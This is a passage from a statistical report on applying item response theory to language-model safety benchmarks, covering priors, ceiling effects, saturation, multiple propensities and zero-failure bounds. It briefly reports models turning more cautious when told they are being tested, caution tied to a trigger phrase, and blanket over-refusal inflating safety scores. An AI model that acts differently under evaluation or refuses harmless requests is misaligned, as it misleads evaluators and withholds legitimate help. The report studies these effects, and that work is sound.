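*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the four-parameter version to language models. Its method, PSN-IRT, uses two neural networks. One estimates θ from a model's identity, and the other estimates a, b, c and d from an item's identity. The formula combines these values into a predicted probability, and training adjusts both networks until the predictions match the results as closely as possible. The data were 12 models' answers to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, mostly on knowledge, mathematics and coding. Guessing rates were high on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU. Unusually high rates may also mean that a model had seen the answers in training. The upper limit, which Zhou and colleagues call feasibility, was low on two science benchmarks, probably because some questions were vague.

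The method estimates four numbers per item from 12 right-or-wrong answers, one from each model, which is very little evidence. When Zhou and colleagues refitted it on random subsets of items, the new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95, but those refits used the same 12 models. A different set of models could have given quite different values.

In a safety test, c could represent a model too weak to carry out the harmful request, so that its useless answer counts as safe. A limit d below 1 could represent a scoring rule that sometimes rejects a proper refusal. Near the ceiling, even a small change in d can greatly change the estimate of θ. On items of difficulty 0, a safe rate of 94% implies θ = 2.75 if d is 1, but θ = 4.54 if d is 0.95. These extra parameters are hard to estimate. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared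 all four versions on eight safety benchmarks and kept to the two-parameter model.

### Estimating models and items together

Researchers observe neither θ nor b, only a table of safe and unsafe responses with one row for each model and one column for each item. They look for the values that make this table most probable. Birnbaum describes a procedure for the two-parameter model:

1. Rank the test-takers by raw score and use the ranks to assign each a provisional θ.
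2. Treating these values as correct, find the a and b for each item that make the responses to it most probable.
3. Treating the items as known, find the θ for each test-taker at which the expected score, weighted by discrimination, equals the observed one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, used a similar procedure in the 1960s to estimate values for 3,000 people and 90 items at once.

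A common alternative, marginal maximum likelihood, assumes that the values of θ follow a bell curve and averages over that curve while estimating the item parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used it, then estimated each model's θ with those parameters held fixed. Their data had the opposite shape from Lord's, with thousands of items and at most 192 models. With so few models, an item can perfectly separate those with higher θ from those with lower θ, which makes its best-fitting discrimination infinite. They prevented this with priors, which are assumptions about a value's plausible range that pull extreme estimates back toward it.

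The responses alone don't determine where zero falls on the scale or how large its units are. Adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves each difference θ − b unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. They also stay the same if every θ and b is doubled and every a is halved. Analysts therefore set the zero point and unit by convention. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), for instance, assumes the latent values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A θ of 3 in one study need not match a θ of 3 in another, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates do not automatically carry over from one population of models to another.

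This convention can hide the effect of an intervention. Suppose a researcher analyses ten models before training and again afterwards, setting the average θ to 0 each time. The estimated average gain is then zero, however well the training worked. To avoid this, researchers must analyse both versions of each model together or reuse the item values from the first analysis in the second.

### Equal gains, opposite rankings

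Suppose model L starts low, at θ = 0, and model H starts high, at θ = 3. Training raises each by 1 logit. We test both on items of a single difficulty, all with a = 1.

| Difficulty of the items | Model L | Model H | Larger raw gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% to 73.1% (+23.1) | 95.3% to 98.2% (+2.9) | L |
| 2 | 11.9% to 26.9% (+15.0) | 73.1% to 88.1% (+15.0) | Equal |
| 3 | 4.7% to 11.9% (+7.2) | 50.0% to 73.1% (+23.1) | H |

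On the easiest test, L appears to gain nearly eight times as much as H, so a researcher who used only that test would conclude that training helps the less safe model more. The hardest test would lead to the opposite conclusion, because there H appears to gain three times as much as L.

The expected-score curve explains these reversals. It is the average of the item curves, and it gives the safe rate we should expect at each value of θ:

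T(θ) = [P₁(θ) + P₂(θ) + … + Pₙ(θ)] / n

The raw gain is T(θ₁) − T(θ₀). If the latent gain is small, the curve is nearly straight between the two points, so

raw gain ≈ slope of T × latent gain

The slope of a single item's curve is aP(1 − P), and the slope of T is the average over the items. With a = 1, the slope is 0.25 where the safe rate is 50% and 0.045 where it is 95%. On the easiest test, a latent gain of 0.1 logits therefore adds 2.5 points to L's safe rate but less than half a point to H's. Over a gain of a full logit the slope changes, so the slope at the midpoint gives a better approximation. For H on the easiest test, the midpoint slope is 0.028, so the predicted gain is 2.8 points, compared with a true gain of 2.9.

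The log-odds change discussed earlier equals the latent gain only if all the items have the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1. Model A, which rose from 60% to 80%, would then have gained 0.98 logits, and model B, which rose from 90% to 97%, would have gained 1.28. If instead half of the items have a difficulty of −2 and half a difficulty of 2, A's θ must have risen from 0.91 to 2.45, a gain of 1.54, and B's from 3.41 to 4.77, a gain of 1.36. A now has the larger gain because it was already passing most of the easy items and needed a large increase in θ to pass more of the hard ones. Two researchers who measured the same safe rates on different tests could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which model gained more, each correct for the test used.

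Some comparisons of gains hold on every test. Each item's curve rises with θ, so the expected-score curve rises too, and switching tests changes the scale but preserves the order of expected scores. Loftus's rule about crossovers therefore applies here. If one model starts below another in θ and finishes above it, it has the larger expected gain on any set of items, provided that the same item curves apply to both models. L starts and finishes below H, so which of them gains more can depend on the test.

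### How many items a measurement needs

Ceilings reduce precision as well as raw gains. Fisher information measures how precisely a response locates a model's θ. Birnbaum defines the information in a test score as the squared slope of the expected score divided by the variance of the score. For one item, the slope is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), so the information is

I(θ) = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

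The information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A standard error of 0.3 logits therefore requires total information of 1/0.3² = 11.1. With a = 1, an item whose difficulty matches the model's θ provides 0.25, so the test needs about 44 such items. An item that is 3 logits too easy provides 0.045, so a test made up of these items needs about 246. If the items are 5 logits too easy, the test needs about 1,670.

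A ceiling reduces random variation, because a model that is nearly always safe gets nearly the same score each time, but it reduces the slope of the item's response curve more. On an item 3 logits too easy, the standard deviation of a response is 43% of its maximum, while the slope is 18% of its maximum. If the item also has an upper limit of 95%, the information falls by more than half, and the number of items needed rises from 246 to about 519.

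The difference between two models' gains is more uncertain than either gain alone, because each gain is itself the difference between two estimates of θ. If the four estimates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.3 logits, then each gain has a standard error of about 0.42 and the difference between the gains has one of 0.6. Even a true difference of one logit would then be less than two standard errors from zero.

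More discriminating items help only when the model's ability is close to their difficulty. If a = 2, a matched item supplies four times as much information as one with a = 1, and 11 items are enough. But when the items are 3 logits too easy, a test with a = 2 needs about 1,130 items, over four times as many as with a = 1, because the steeper curve has already flattened out at that distance.

Zhou and colleagues observed this with real models. They selected small sets of items in several ways and compared how each set ranked the stronger models with rankings based on human preferences. The 400 most discriminating items gave all of these models the same score. A set of 1,000 items with high Fisher information had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human preference rankings, compared with 0.24 for the full collection. These values are consistent with a ranking of only seven models, so a few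 pairs changing places accounts for the difference. The benchmarks were also too easy for the best models. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1, while the strongest models had θ well above 3.

No single item difficulty suits two models that start at very different ability levels. Lord (1952), in *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test*, found that a test with items of varied difficulty discriminates less well near any one level than a test with equally discriminating items matched to that level. Items at 2 logits, halfway between the ranges of L and H, are a tolerable compromise. Each model is about 1.5 logits from them during training, and at that distance about 75 items give a standard error of 0.3 logits. Adaptive testing avoids the compromise by giving each model items near its own level.

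### Perfect scores

If a model passes every item, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of θ, because the likelihood of a perfect score always rises with θ. That likelihood is the product of the probabilities of passing each item, and each of these rises with θ. On 30 items of difficulty 0, the probability of a perfect score is 23% at θ = 3, 82% at θ = 5 and 99.9% at θ = 10. The textbook chapter *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* describes this as a fundamental limitation of maximum-likelihood scoring.

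A prior makes the estimate finite. The analyst multiplies the likelihood by a bell curve that describes how common they think each value of θ is, then takes the value of θ where the product peaks. If the curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a perfect score on those 30 items gives θ = 2.43, and if the standard deviation is 2, the same score gives 3.50. The whole difference comes from the analyst's assumption. More items add some evidence, since a perfect score on 300 of them gives 4.24 under the narrower prior.

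Other corrections give different estimates. The half-point correction from the previous section gives 4.11 here. It comes from Haldane, according to dexter-psychometrics' *Hot on the trail of Warm* (2020). In *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability in Item Response Theory*, Warm (1989) instead weighted the likelihood to remove most of the bias of ordinary estimates. When all items are equally difficult, his estimate is the same as Haldane's. Magis and Verhelst proved in *On the Finiteness of the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability* that Warm's method always gives a finite estimate in the one- to four-parameter models. A finite estimate is convenient for computing averages, but a perfect score still sets only a lower bound on the model's propensity.

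### Do latent scores prevent false interactions?

Susan Embretson argued for latent scores in *Item Response Theory Models and Spurious Interaction Effects in Factorial ANOVA Designs* (1996). She simulated experiments in which group and treatment effects added up on the latent scale, with no interaction between them. Raw scores could still produce significant interactions, particularly when a test was too easy or too hard for the people taking it. Estimates of θ, the latent score, largely avoided this problem.

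For example, L and H have equal true gains, so the interaction in θ is zero. In raw points, the interaction is 20.2 in L's favour on the easiest test and 15.9 in H's favour on the hardest. Morse, Johanson and Griffeth (2012) extended the argument from right-or-wrong items to items with several response categories, such as a judge's rating from 1 to 5. They also found that raw scores produced too many false interactions under some conditions and that IRT scores produced fewer.

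The remedy works less well near a ceiling, because priors pull high estimates down. Suppose L and H take 30 items of difficulty 0, each scores exactly what the curves predict, and the analyst uses the narrower prior. L's estimated θ goes from 0 to 0.86. H's goes from 2.04 to 2.27, although its true value rose from 3 to 4. The estimated gains are 0.86 and 0.23, so the false interaction reappears on the latent scale. With 330 items the estimated gains are much more accurate, at 0.98 and 0.70, but L still appears to respond more. A researcher who reports latent gains for very safe models should therefore check how much those gains change under a wider prior.

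### Are the intervals on the latent scale equal?

Embretson treats effects that are additive in θ as showing no interaction. But Loftus's objection to raw scores also applies to θ, because we can rescale it in any way that preserves order and adjust the item curves to match without changing any predicted probability.

Birnbaum shows that we can rewrite the Rasch model by replacing θ with the strength s = e^θ and b with t = e^b, which gives P = s / (s + t) and identical predictions. L's strength then rises from 1 to 2.7 and H's from 20.1 to 54.6, so H gains 20 times as much. Both strengths grew by the same factor, but the responses don't determine whether we should compare ratios or differences.

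*Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) reviews the long dispute that follows from this. One of its examples is a cubic transformation of θ that Lord published in 1975, which removed an awkward correlation between items' difficulty and discrimination. Lord saw "no firm basis" for preferring the original scale. On his new scale, H's step from 3 to 4 is about 2.7 times as long as L's step from 0 to 1. Lord fitted the function to tests taken by people, so the ratio only illustrates how far an apparently reasonable scale can depart from logits.

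Birnbaum points out that we can choose the shape of one item's curve by convention, since this only defines the scale, but the data then determine the curves of all the other items. If we make the first curve logistic, the others may not be. If a single logistic formula fits every item, that is therefore an empirical finding about the responses.

Ballou bases a defence of equal intervals on this kind of structure. It comes from conjoint measurement, a theory of how to construct scales for two factors from their joint effect. The theory measures a change in a test-taker by the change in item difficulty that cancels it out. L is safe on 11.9% of items of difficulty 2 before training and on the same share of items of difficulty 3 afterwards. For H, the share is 73.1% in both cases. Replacing the easier items with the harder ones cancels both gains, so in this sense the gains are equal. If they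 also match whichever pair of items we use to compare them, and some technical conditions hold, only the scale's origin and unit are arbitrary. Stretching the scale unevenly would still preserve the order of the models, but equal distances would no longer represent equal trade-offs.

Ballou accepts this proof but denies that fitting an IRT model is enough to establish equal intervals, because the responses must have the required structure. He criticises a Chicago research group that claimed a Rasch analysis let it directly compare the gains of students and schools that started at different levels. Alignment researchers would like to make the same claim about language models. A model may also fit well partly because test makers often discard items that don't suit it.

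Another difficulty with the two-parameter model is that the curves for two items can cross. An item with a = 2 and b = 0 is harder than an item with a = 1 and b = 0 for a model at θ = −1, but easier for a model at θ = 1. The simple form of conjoint measurement requires items to have the same order of difficulty for all test-takers. Linacre, a defender of the Rasch tradition, argues that only Rasch models can be shown to have equal units. Ballou replies that this "goes too far", because a more general version of the theory allows for differences in discrimination.

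Testing the structure requires a lot of data. One condition can be tested as in the previous section, with three models and with three items in place of the three stages of training. That test needs the true probabilities, but a researcher usually has only one response from each model to each item. Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, evaluated an improved version of a Bayesian method that allows for the resulting error. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* found that such a method worked consistently with 1,000 test-takers but had too little power with 250. Zhou and colleagues had 12 models, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had at most 192. By that standard, studies of this size can't confirm equal intervals for language models.

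Even a confirmed interval scale might not measure what we care about. Ballou imagines a factory that rotates 30 workers among 30 machines and records the daily output of each pair. A measurement theorist uses these records to build a valid interval scale of worker productivity. An engineer with a stopwatch then discovers that output depends only on the share of time each worker spends working and the share of time each machine runs. The engineer's scale, the share of time worked, is also valid, and the theorist's scale is its logarithm. A worker who goes from working 40% of the day to 80% and another who goes from 45% to 90% gain equally on the theorist's scale, but the second gains more on the engineer's, so the firm has to decide which kind of gain it wants to reward.

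Scores from American schools show that this matters in practice. Ballou reproduces results for a widely used achievement test that its publisher first scaled with IRT in 1981. Average reading scores rose by 91 points between the first and second grades but by only 5 between the eleventh and twelfth. In mathematics, the gains fell from 186 points to none. Older students may learn less of what the test covers, or the scale may compress the top. IRT assumes that raising the probability of success from 10% to 90% takes the same increase in θ on a very hard question as on a very easy one. Anyone who thinks that mastering harder material takes more learning would want a scale with longer steps at the top. Similarly, someone who thinks that the last few percentage points of safety are the hardest to achieve would rate H's gain above L's.

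Wendy Yen, a psychometrician whom Ballou quotes, concluded that "choosing the right scale is not an option", and that test users must instead pick the best one for their purpose. This seems right for θ as well. If the item curves fit, θ corrects for the difficulty of the test even if its intervals aren't equal, so researchers no longer mistake an easy set of prompts for a weak response to training. Under the Rasch model, equal gains in θ also multiply the odds of a safe response by the same factor on every item. But they don't show that training changed two models' internal workings equally, or that the last logit was as hard to achieve as the first. A larger gain in θ therefore means a larger change in the odds on test items, and researchers need further evidence to conclude that the model is more receptive to training.

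## What can a safety test still show when most models pass it?

Many published safety tests are too easy for the models that researchers now compare. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, includes four collections of harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of 92% to 94% on three of them across 81 models. The fourth, HarmBench, has 400 prompts and an average pass rate of 67%. It was the only one with results that varied enough for the researchers to analyse item by item.

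Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has achieved. They studied 60 text benchmarks, comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with its standard error. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them, which on their index means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. That count depends heavily on how they measured test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, they replaced the number of items with its square root, so a test of 400 items counts as 20. With the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same saturation category, although their ranking hardly changes.

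Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news. If every model passes a valid test, the models may have mastered the task. The same scores could also come from a test that is too small or too easy to detect the remaining differences between models.

### Separating models above 95%

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, looked for such differences in the item-level results of six benchmarks.

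| Benchmark | Content | Models | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Adversarial prompts in 314 risk categories | 82 | 5,694 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Adversarial dialogues written by people | 77 | 1,000 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 77 | 400 |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice safety questions | 29 | 11,435 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Harmful requests in five areas | 77 | 100 |
| WMDP (Bio) | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 29 | 1,273 |

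They took the scores for SafetyBench and WMDP from their own runs and the rest from HELM Safety. When a judge rated responses on a scale, they counted only the highest rating as safe. On WMDP, a wrong answer counts as safe because a correct one reveals dangerous knowledge.

They fitted the two-parameter logistic model separately to each benchmark, then estimated each language model's θ using a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models had safe rates above 95%, but their θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with safe rates of 95.7% and 99.9% could therefore be nearly five units apart. On HarmBench, 19 models scored above 95%, and their θ values varied even more widely. No model reached 95% on AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench or WMDP.

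Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that θ ranks the safest models more finely than the safe rate does. They also selected small, fixed sets of items that ranked the models much as the full benchmarks did. For AIR-Bench 2024, 0.2% of the items gave a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full results. A correlation this high is easy to reach because the models in the pool differ widely, so even a crude test can order them. On HarmBench, 17 items chosen at random gave a correlation of 0.92. Roughly ranking a mixed group of models is much easier than measuring how far one very safe model moved after fine-tuning.

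### How much of the separation is information?

On 1,000 items, safe rates of 95.7% and 99.9% mean 43 failures against one, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. Counting failures shows this without estimating θ, and the log-odds of the two rates already differ by 3.8. On every benchmark, the rank correlation between θ and the safe rate was at least 0.97, so θ mostly widens the spacing between models and barely changes their order.

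How far apart the models' θ estimates are depends partly on the prior. Suppose all 1,000 items have a discrimination of 1 and the same difficulty, chosen so that a model with 957 safe responses gets a θ of 1.19 under the prior that Spagliardi and colleagues used. We can then change the prior while keeping the items fixed.

| Safe responses out of 1,000 | θ, prior SD 1 | θ, prior SD 2 | θ, no prior |
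|---|---|---|---|
| 957 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| 995 | 2.94 | 3.26 | 3.41 |
| 999 | 3.51 | 4.29 | 5.02 |
| 1,000 | 3.71 | 4.83 | Infinite |

The prior hardly changes the estimate for the model with 43 failures, but it moves the estimate for the model with one failure by 1.5 units. The gap between the two estimates is 2.3 units under the narrow prior, 3.1 under the wider one and 3.8 with no prior. The published gap is larger still, perhaps because real items vary in difficulty and discrimination. Going from 999 passes to 1,000 raises a model's estimate by 0.2 units under the narrow prior, by 0.5 under the wider one and by an unlimited amount with no prior.

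The narrow prior also fits these models badly. It puts about 12% of models above 1.19, but at least 87% were above that level on Anthropic Red Team. It also puts the probability of a θ above 6 at less than one in a billion. Since the prior pulls high estimates down, the true spread could be wider than the published one. Either way, the highest estimates are a poor basis for comparing gains.

Precision is also low when a model passes almost every item. If items have a discrimination of 1 and failures are rare, the total information is roughly the expected number of failures, however many items the model passes. A test of 1,000 items on which a model fails five therefore measures it about as precisely as 20 items it had a 50% chance of passing. Ignoring the prior, the standard error is about 0.15 logits with 43 expected failures, 0.45 with five and 1 with one.

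If two models give 995 and 999 safe responses to the same 1,000 prompts, the evidence that the second is safer is strongest when their results differ on only four prompts, all in its favour. Even then the evidence is weak, because four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. A single mistake by the judge could also change the safer model's failures from one to two.

Weighting items by their discrimination, as the two-parameter model does, can add information to the raw count only if the discriminations are accurate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked the accuracy of these estimates by splitting their language models into two halves and fitting each half separately. Without priors, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept on average only 28% of it in the other half on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and 38% on HarmBench. The highest estimates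 tend to be ones that chance error has raised, so they fall when the same items are estimated from other models. Priors on the item values raised the figures to 68% and 76%. Spagliardi and colleagues also used priors, but most of their models passed nearly everything on Anthropic Red Team, leaving few failures for estimating each item's discrimination.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested item response theory in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. Fitting methods that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings and item values when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. SafetyBench and WMDP have only 29 models each, and abilities on Anthropic Red Team don't follow a bell curve. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, Jiang and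 colleagues found that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item values well. They recommend simulating responses from one's own fitted model and checking whether refitting recovers the values used in the simulation.

Spagliardi and colleagues checked that their statistical model reproduced how often each item received a safe response, and the typical error was at most 4 percentage points. But they used the same responses to fit the model and to check it, and an item that nearly every model passes is easy to predict. A better test would be whether θ on a saturated benchmark predicts safe rates on a harder one. AIR-Bench 2024 would be suitable because no model scores close to its ceiling and its scores come from the same leaderboard. If θ from Anthropic Red Team predicted those scores better than the raw safe rate did, the extra separation would be informative.

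### One score, several behaviours

Using a single θ also assumes that one propensity underlies all the responses. Stewart and colleagues tested this on HarmBench, which, after they dropped two items, had 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several statistical models to the rest and predicted the hidden ones, repeating this for five random splits.

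They scored the predictions by log-loss, which penalises wrong predictions more heavily when they are confident. The best model that gave each language model one θ had a log-loss of 0.322. Giving each language model three values of θ, one for each type of request, reduced it to 0.258. The propensities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but the propensity for copyright requests correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a model's output of protected text depends mainly on what it memorised in training, which has little to do with recognising and declining a dangerous request. When they removed the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests still improved predictions in all five splits, but log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278.

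One of their results casts doubt on the fitting method. With a single θ, the two-parameter model had a log-loss of 0.470, much worse than the Rasch model's 0.330, and it also fitted the training responses worse. The two-parameter model should fit the training data at least as well, because the Rasch model is a special case of it, so the software probably failed to find good parameter values. The evidence still supports several dimensions, because separating the three types also lowered the Rasch model's log-loss, from 0.330 to 0.263. But Spagliardi and colleagues used the same software, with different settings, to fit a two-parameter model with one θ to HarmBench, which is another reason their estimates need an independent check.

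Assuming that a test measures one propensity can affect comparisons between developers' models. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall θ and found 13 HarmBench items on which the two groups still differed. When they matched the models separately for each type of request, the groups differed on only one item. Much of the apparent difference may therefore have come from combining unlike behaviours in one score. The evidence is limited because the groups had only 21 and 11 models and the matching used the same items it was meant to test.

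Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for separate propensities across whole benchmarks. Their eight benchmarks had 5,255 items. They removed items that lacked valid answers or that all 192 models answered the same way, which left 5,067. They then fitted each benchmark separately, giving every language model eight values of θ. For the 134 models with complete data, they used factor analysis to look for a few underlying variables that could produce the observed correlations.

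One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three for the benchmarks that defined them:

- Refusal strictness: HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward refusing harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful and therefore counts in the opposite direction
- Truthfulness: TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer
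- Contextual harm: AdvBench and Health-ORSC

Some of these groupings are hard to explain. For example, Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, is grouped with a test of common misconceptions. The benchmarks also use different scoring methods, ranging from searching for set phrases to using a language model as a judge, which could affect which benchmarks resemble each other. The researchers consider it firmly established only that there are at least two dimensions. When they fitted statistical models directly to the test items, a second dimension greatly improved predictions for unseen models, a third helped about half as much, and a fourth added little.

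Adding dimensions is risky when there are few models or items. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), separate runs of a two-dimensional fit disagreed on 14 of 15 small capability benchmarks. A researcher with a small study should therefore group items by content in advance, as Stewart and colleagues did, rather than rely on software to find the groups.

### Safety scores that track reasoning

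*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, found that some safety benchmarks measure something closer to intelligence. It analysed 100 open-weight models' answers to over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six on reasoning and ten on safety. The method used no information about each benchmark's purpose, yet it found two main dimensions that matched general reasoning and safety. The researchers found the same two dimensions each time they repeated the analysis.

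Most of the jailbreak and harmful-request benchmarks correlated with the safety dimension at between 0.84 and 0.91 in size. Three other tests did not fit so neatly:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with reasoning | Size of correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |

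A BBQ question may describe a grandfather and grandson booking a taxi and ask which of them has trouble with the phone. To answer well, a model must keep track of who did what, so a low score may indicate confusion as much as prejudice. On WMDP, models with weaker reasoning get higher safety scores because they know less. In a comparison of fine-tuned models, training that damaged a model's general ability could therefore look like a safety gain on WMDP and a loss on BBQ.

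Ai2 also found that a single benchmark can mix items that measure different things. HarmBench's copyright requests were much less closely linked to safety than its other items, which agrees with what Stewart and colleagues found on a largely different set of models. In WildJailbreak, 250 of the 2,250 items are harmless prompts that test for over-refusal, and these were more closely linked to reasoning than to safety. ToxiGen, on which the average score was 92%, correlated only weakly with both safety and reasoning, as we'd expect if most models are near its ceiling.

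The two dimensions partly reflect Ai2's choice of reasoning and safety benchmarks, and its models date from March 2025 or earlier. BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method using only each model's benchmark average. But the average was slightly better at ranking models on randomly held-out items, so separate dimensions are more useful for explaining a score than for replacing it.

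### When caution looks like safety

In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The correlation between θ on HarmBench and θ on SORRY-Bench was 0.89, and the correlations of each with θ on OR-Bench-Hard were between −0.67 and −0.77. A fine-tuned model could therefore improve on HarmBench by recognising harm better or by refusing more of everything, and a reader couldn't tell which from its HarmBench score alone.

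These correlations compare different models, so they don't prove that training one model to refuse harmful requests will make it refuse harmless ones. But another experiment by the same researchers shows how easily general caution can look like a safety gain. They used system prompts to tell models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, then gave them HarmBench's direct requests. When the instruction covered every item, θ rose by a median of 1.69 logits and by as much as 3.94. Under the Rasch model, a rise of 1.69 logits increases a safe rate from 60% to 89%, or from 90% to 98%. The median rise required no training, yet it was larger than either model's gain in log-odds in the running example (0.98 for A and 1.28 for B).

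A model that is more cautious on every item is hard to detect from its pattern of answers, because it looks like an ordinary model with a higher θ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calculated how improbable each model's responses were given its estimated θ, a standard way of detecting cheating in human exams. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models, the check caught only 35% of the runs with caution on every item, but 90% or more when the models were cautious only in one harm category or after a trigger phrase.

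A study should report refusal and over-refusal results separately, because averaging them can hide a loss on one test behind a gain on the other. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues raise this objection to single safety scores in general, which can count one behaviour several times and cancel out another. If training raises model A's refusal rate by 20 points on harmful requests and 15 points on harmless ones, but raises model B's by 7 points on harmful requests and not at all on harmless ones, B's training may have been more successful despite the smaller gain on harmful requests.

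### What zero failures allow

When a model passes every item, probability theory can still set a limit on its misbehaviour rate. Suppose that a model misbehaves on a share p of prompts like those in the test and that its responses are independent. The chance that it passes all n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest misbehaviour rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

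upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Items, all passed | Upper limit on the misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 330 | 0.90% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

A perfect score on HarmBench's 400 items is still compatible with a true rate of unsafe responses as high as about 0.75%, or one in every 134 requests. This limit is much higher for small categories. In the study by Taraghi and colleagues, Llama's perfect scores in categories of 30 prompts each are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of nearly 10% in any one of them.

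Two models with perfect scores can also differ greatly in how often they misbehave. A model that misbehaves on 0.5% of prompts has a 13% chance of passing all 400 items, while one that misbehaves a hundredth as often, on 0.005% of prompts, has a 98% chance.

A perfect final score sets a minimum for the effect of fine-tuning but no maximum. Suppose A and B both finish with no failures in 400. If we take their starting pass rates of 60% and 90% as exact, A gained at least 4.5 logits and B at least 2.7. A's minimum is larger only because A started lower.

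Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far our beliefs should change when a red-team test, a deliberate attempt to make a model fail, finds no failures. Kaur compares the hypothesis that the misbehaviour rate is p with the hypothesis that it is half of p. If p is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If p is 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. For a clean result to be ten times as likely under the lower rate, the test needs 458 prompts when p is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%.

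Kaur uses these figures to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. For common harms, a clean result on an existing benchmark is good evidence, and on 520 prompts it outweighs a single observed failure whenever p is above about 0.13%. For rare and catastrophic harms, no practical set of fixed prompts would be large enough, so developers need other evidence.

Detecting an improvement is harder than setting a limit on one model's misbehaviour rate. In Kaur's simulations, a test the size of HarmBench detected a fall in misbehaviour from 1% to 0.5% only 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. These figures assume that the two models' responses are independent. Giving a starting model and its fine-tuned version the same prompts can reduce the number needed. If no prompt that was answered safely before fine-tuning gets an unsafe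 response afterward, the number falls to about 1,350, which is still more than three times the size of HarmBench.

All these limits assume independent responses, but test makers often write many prompts from one template. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between responses to prompts that share a template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 400 prompts count as about 210 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.75% to roughly 1.4%. Kaur calls this an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for formal reports.

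The limits also don't apply to prompts unlike those in the test. Without some assumption that connects test prompts to real ones, even a perfect score sets no limit on misbehaviour in use. Kaur measured the similarity of wording between two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and about 9,000 real requests to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. This is unsurprising, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. A sample of ordinary use also doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

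Kaur also shows that rescoring the same responses, whether with θ or any other score, can't increase the evidence they contain. Stronger attacks can provide more evidence. If a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence when p is 0.1%. Both success rates matter, because a campaign that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence when it fails. To estimate the success rate against unsafe models, a laboratory must try its attack on a model it knows to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost none report having done so.

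## Does fine-tuning affect models differently, or items differently?

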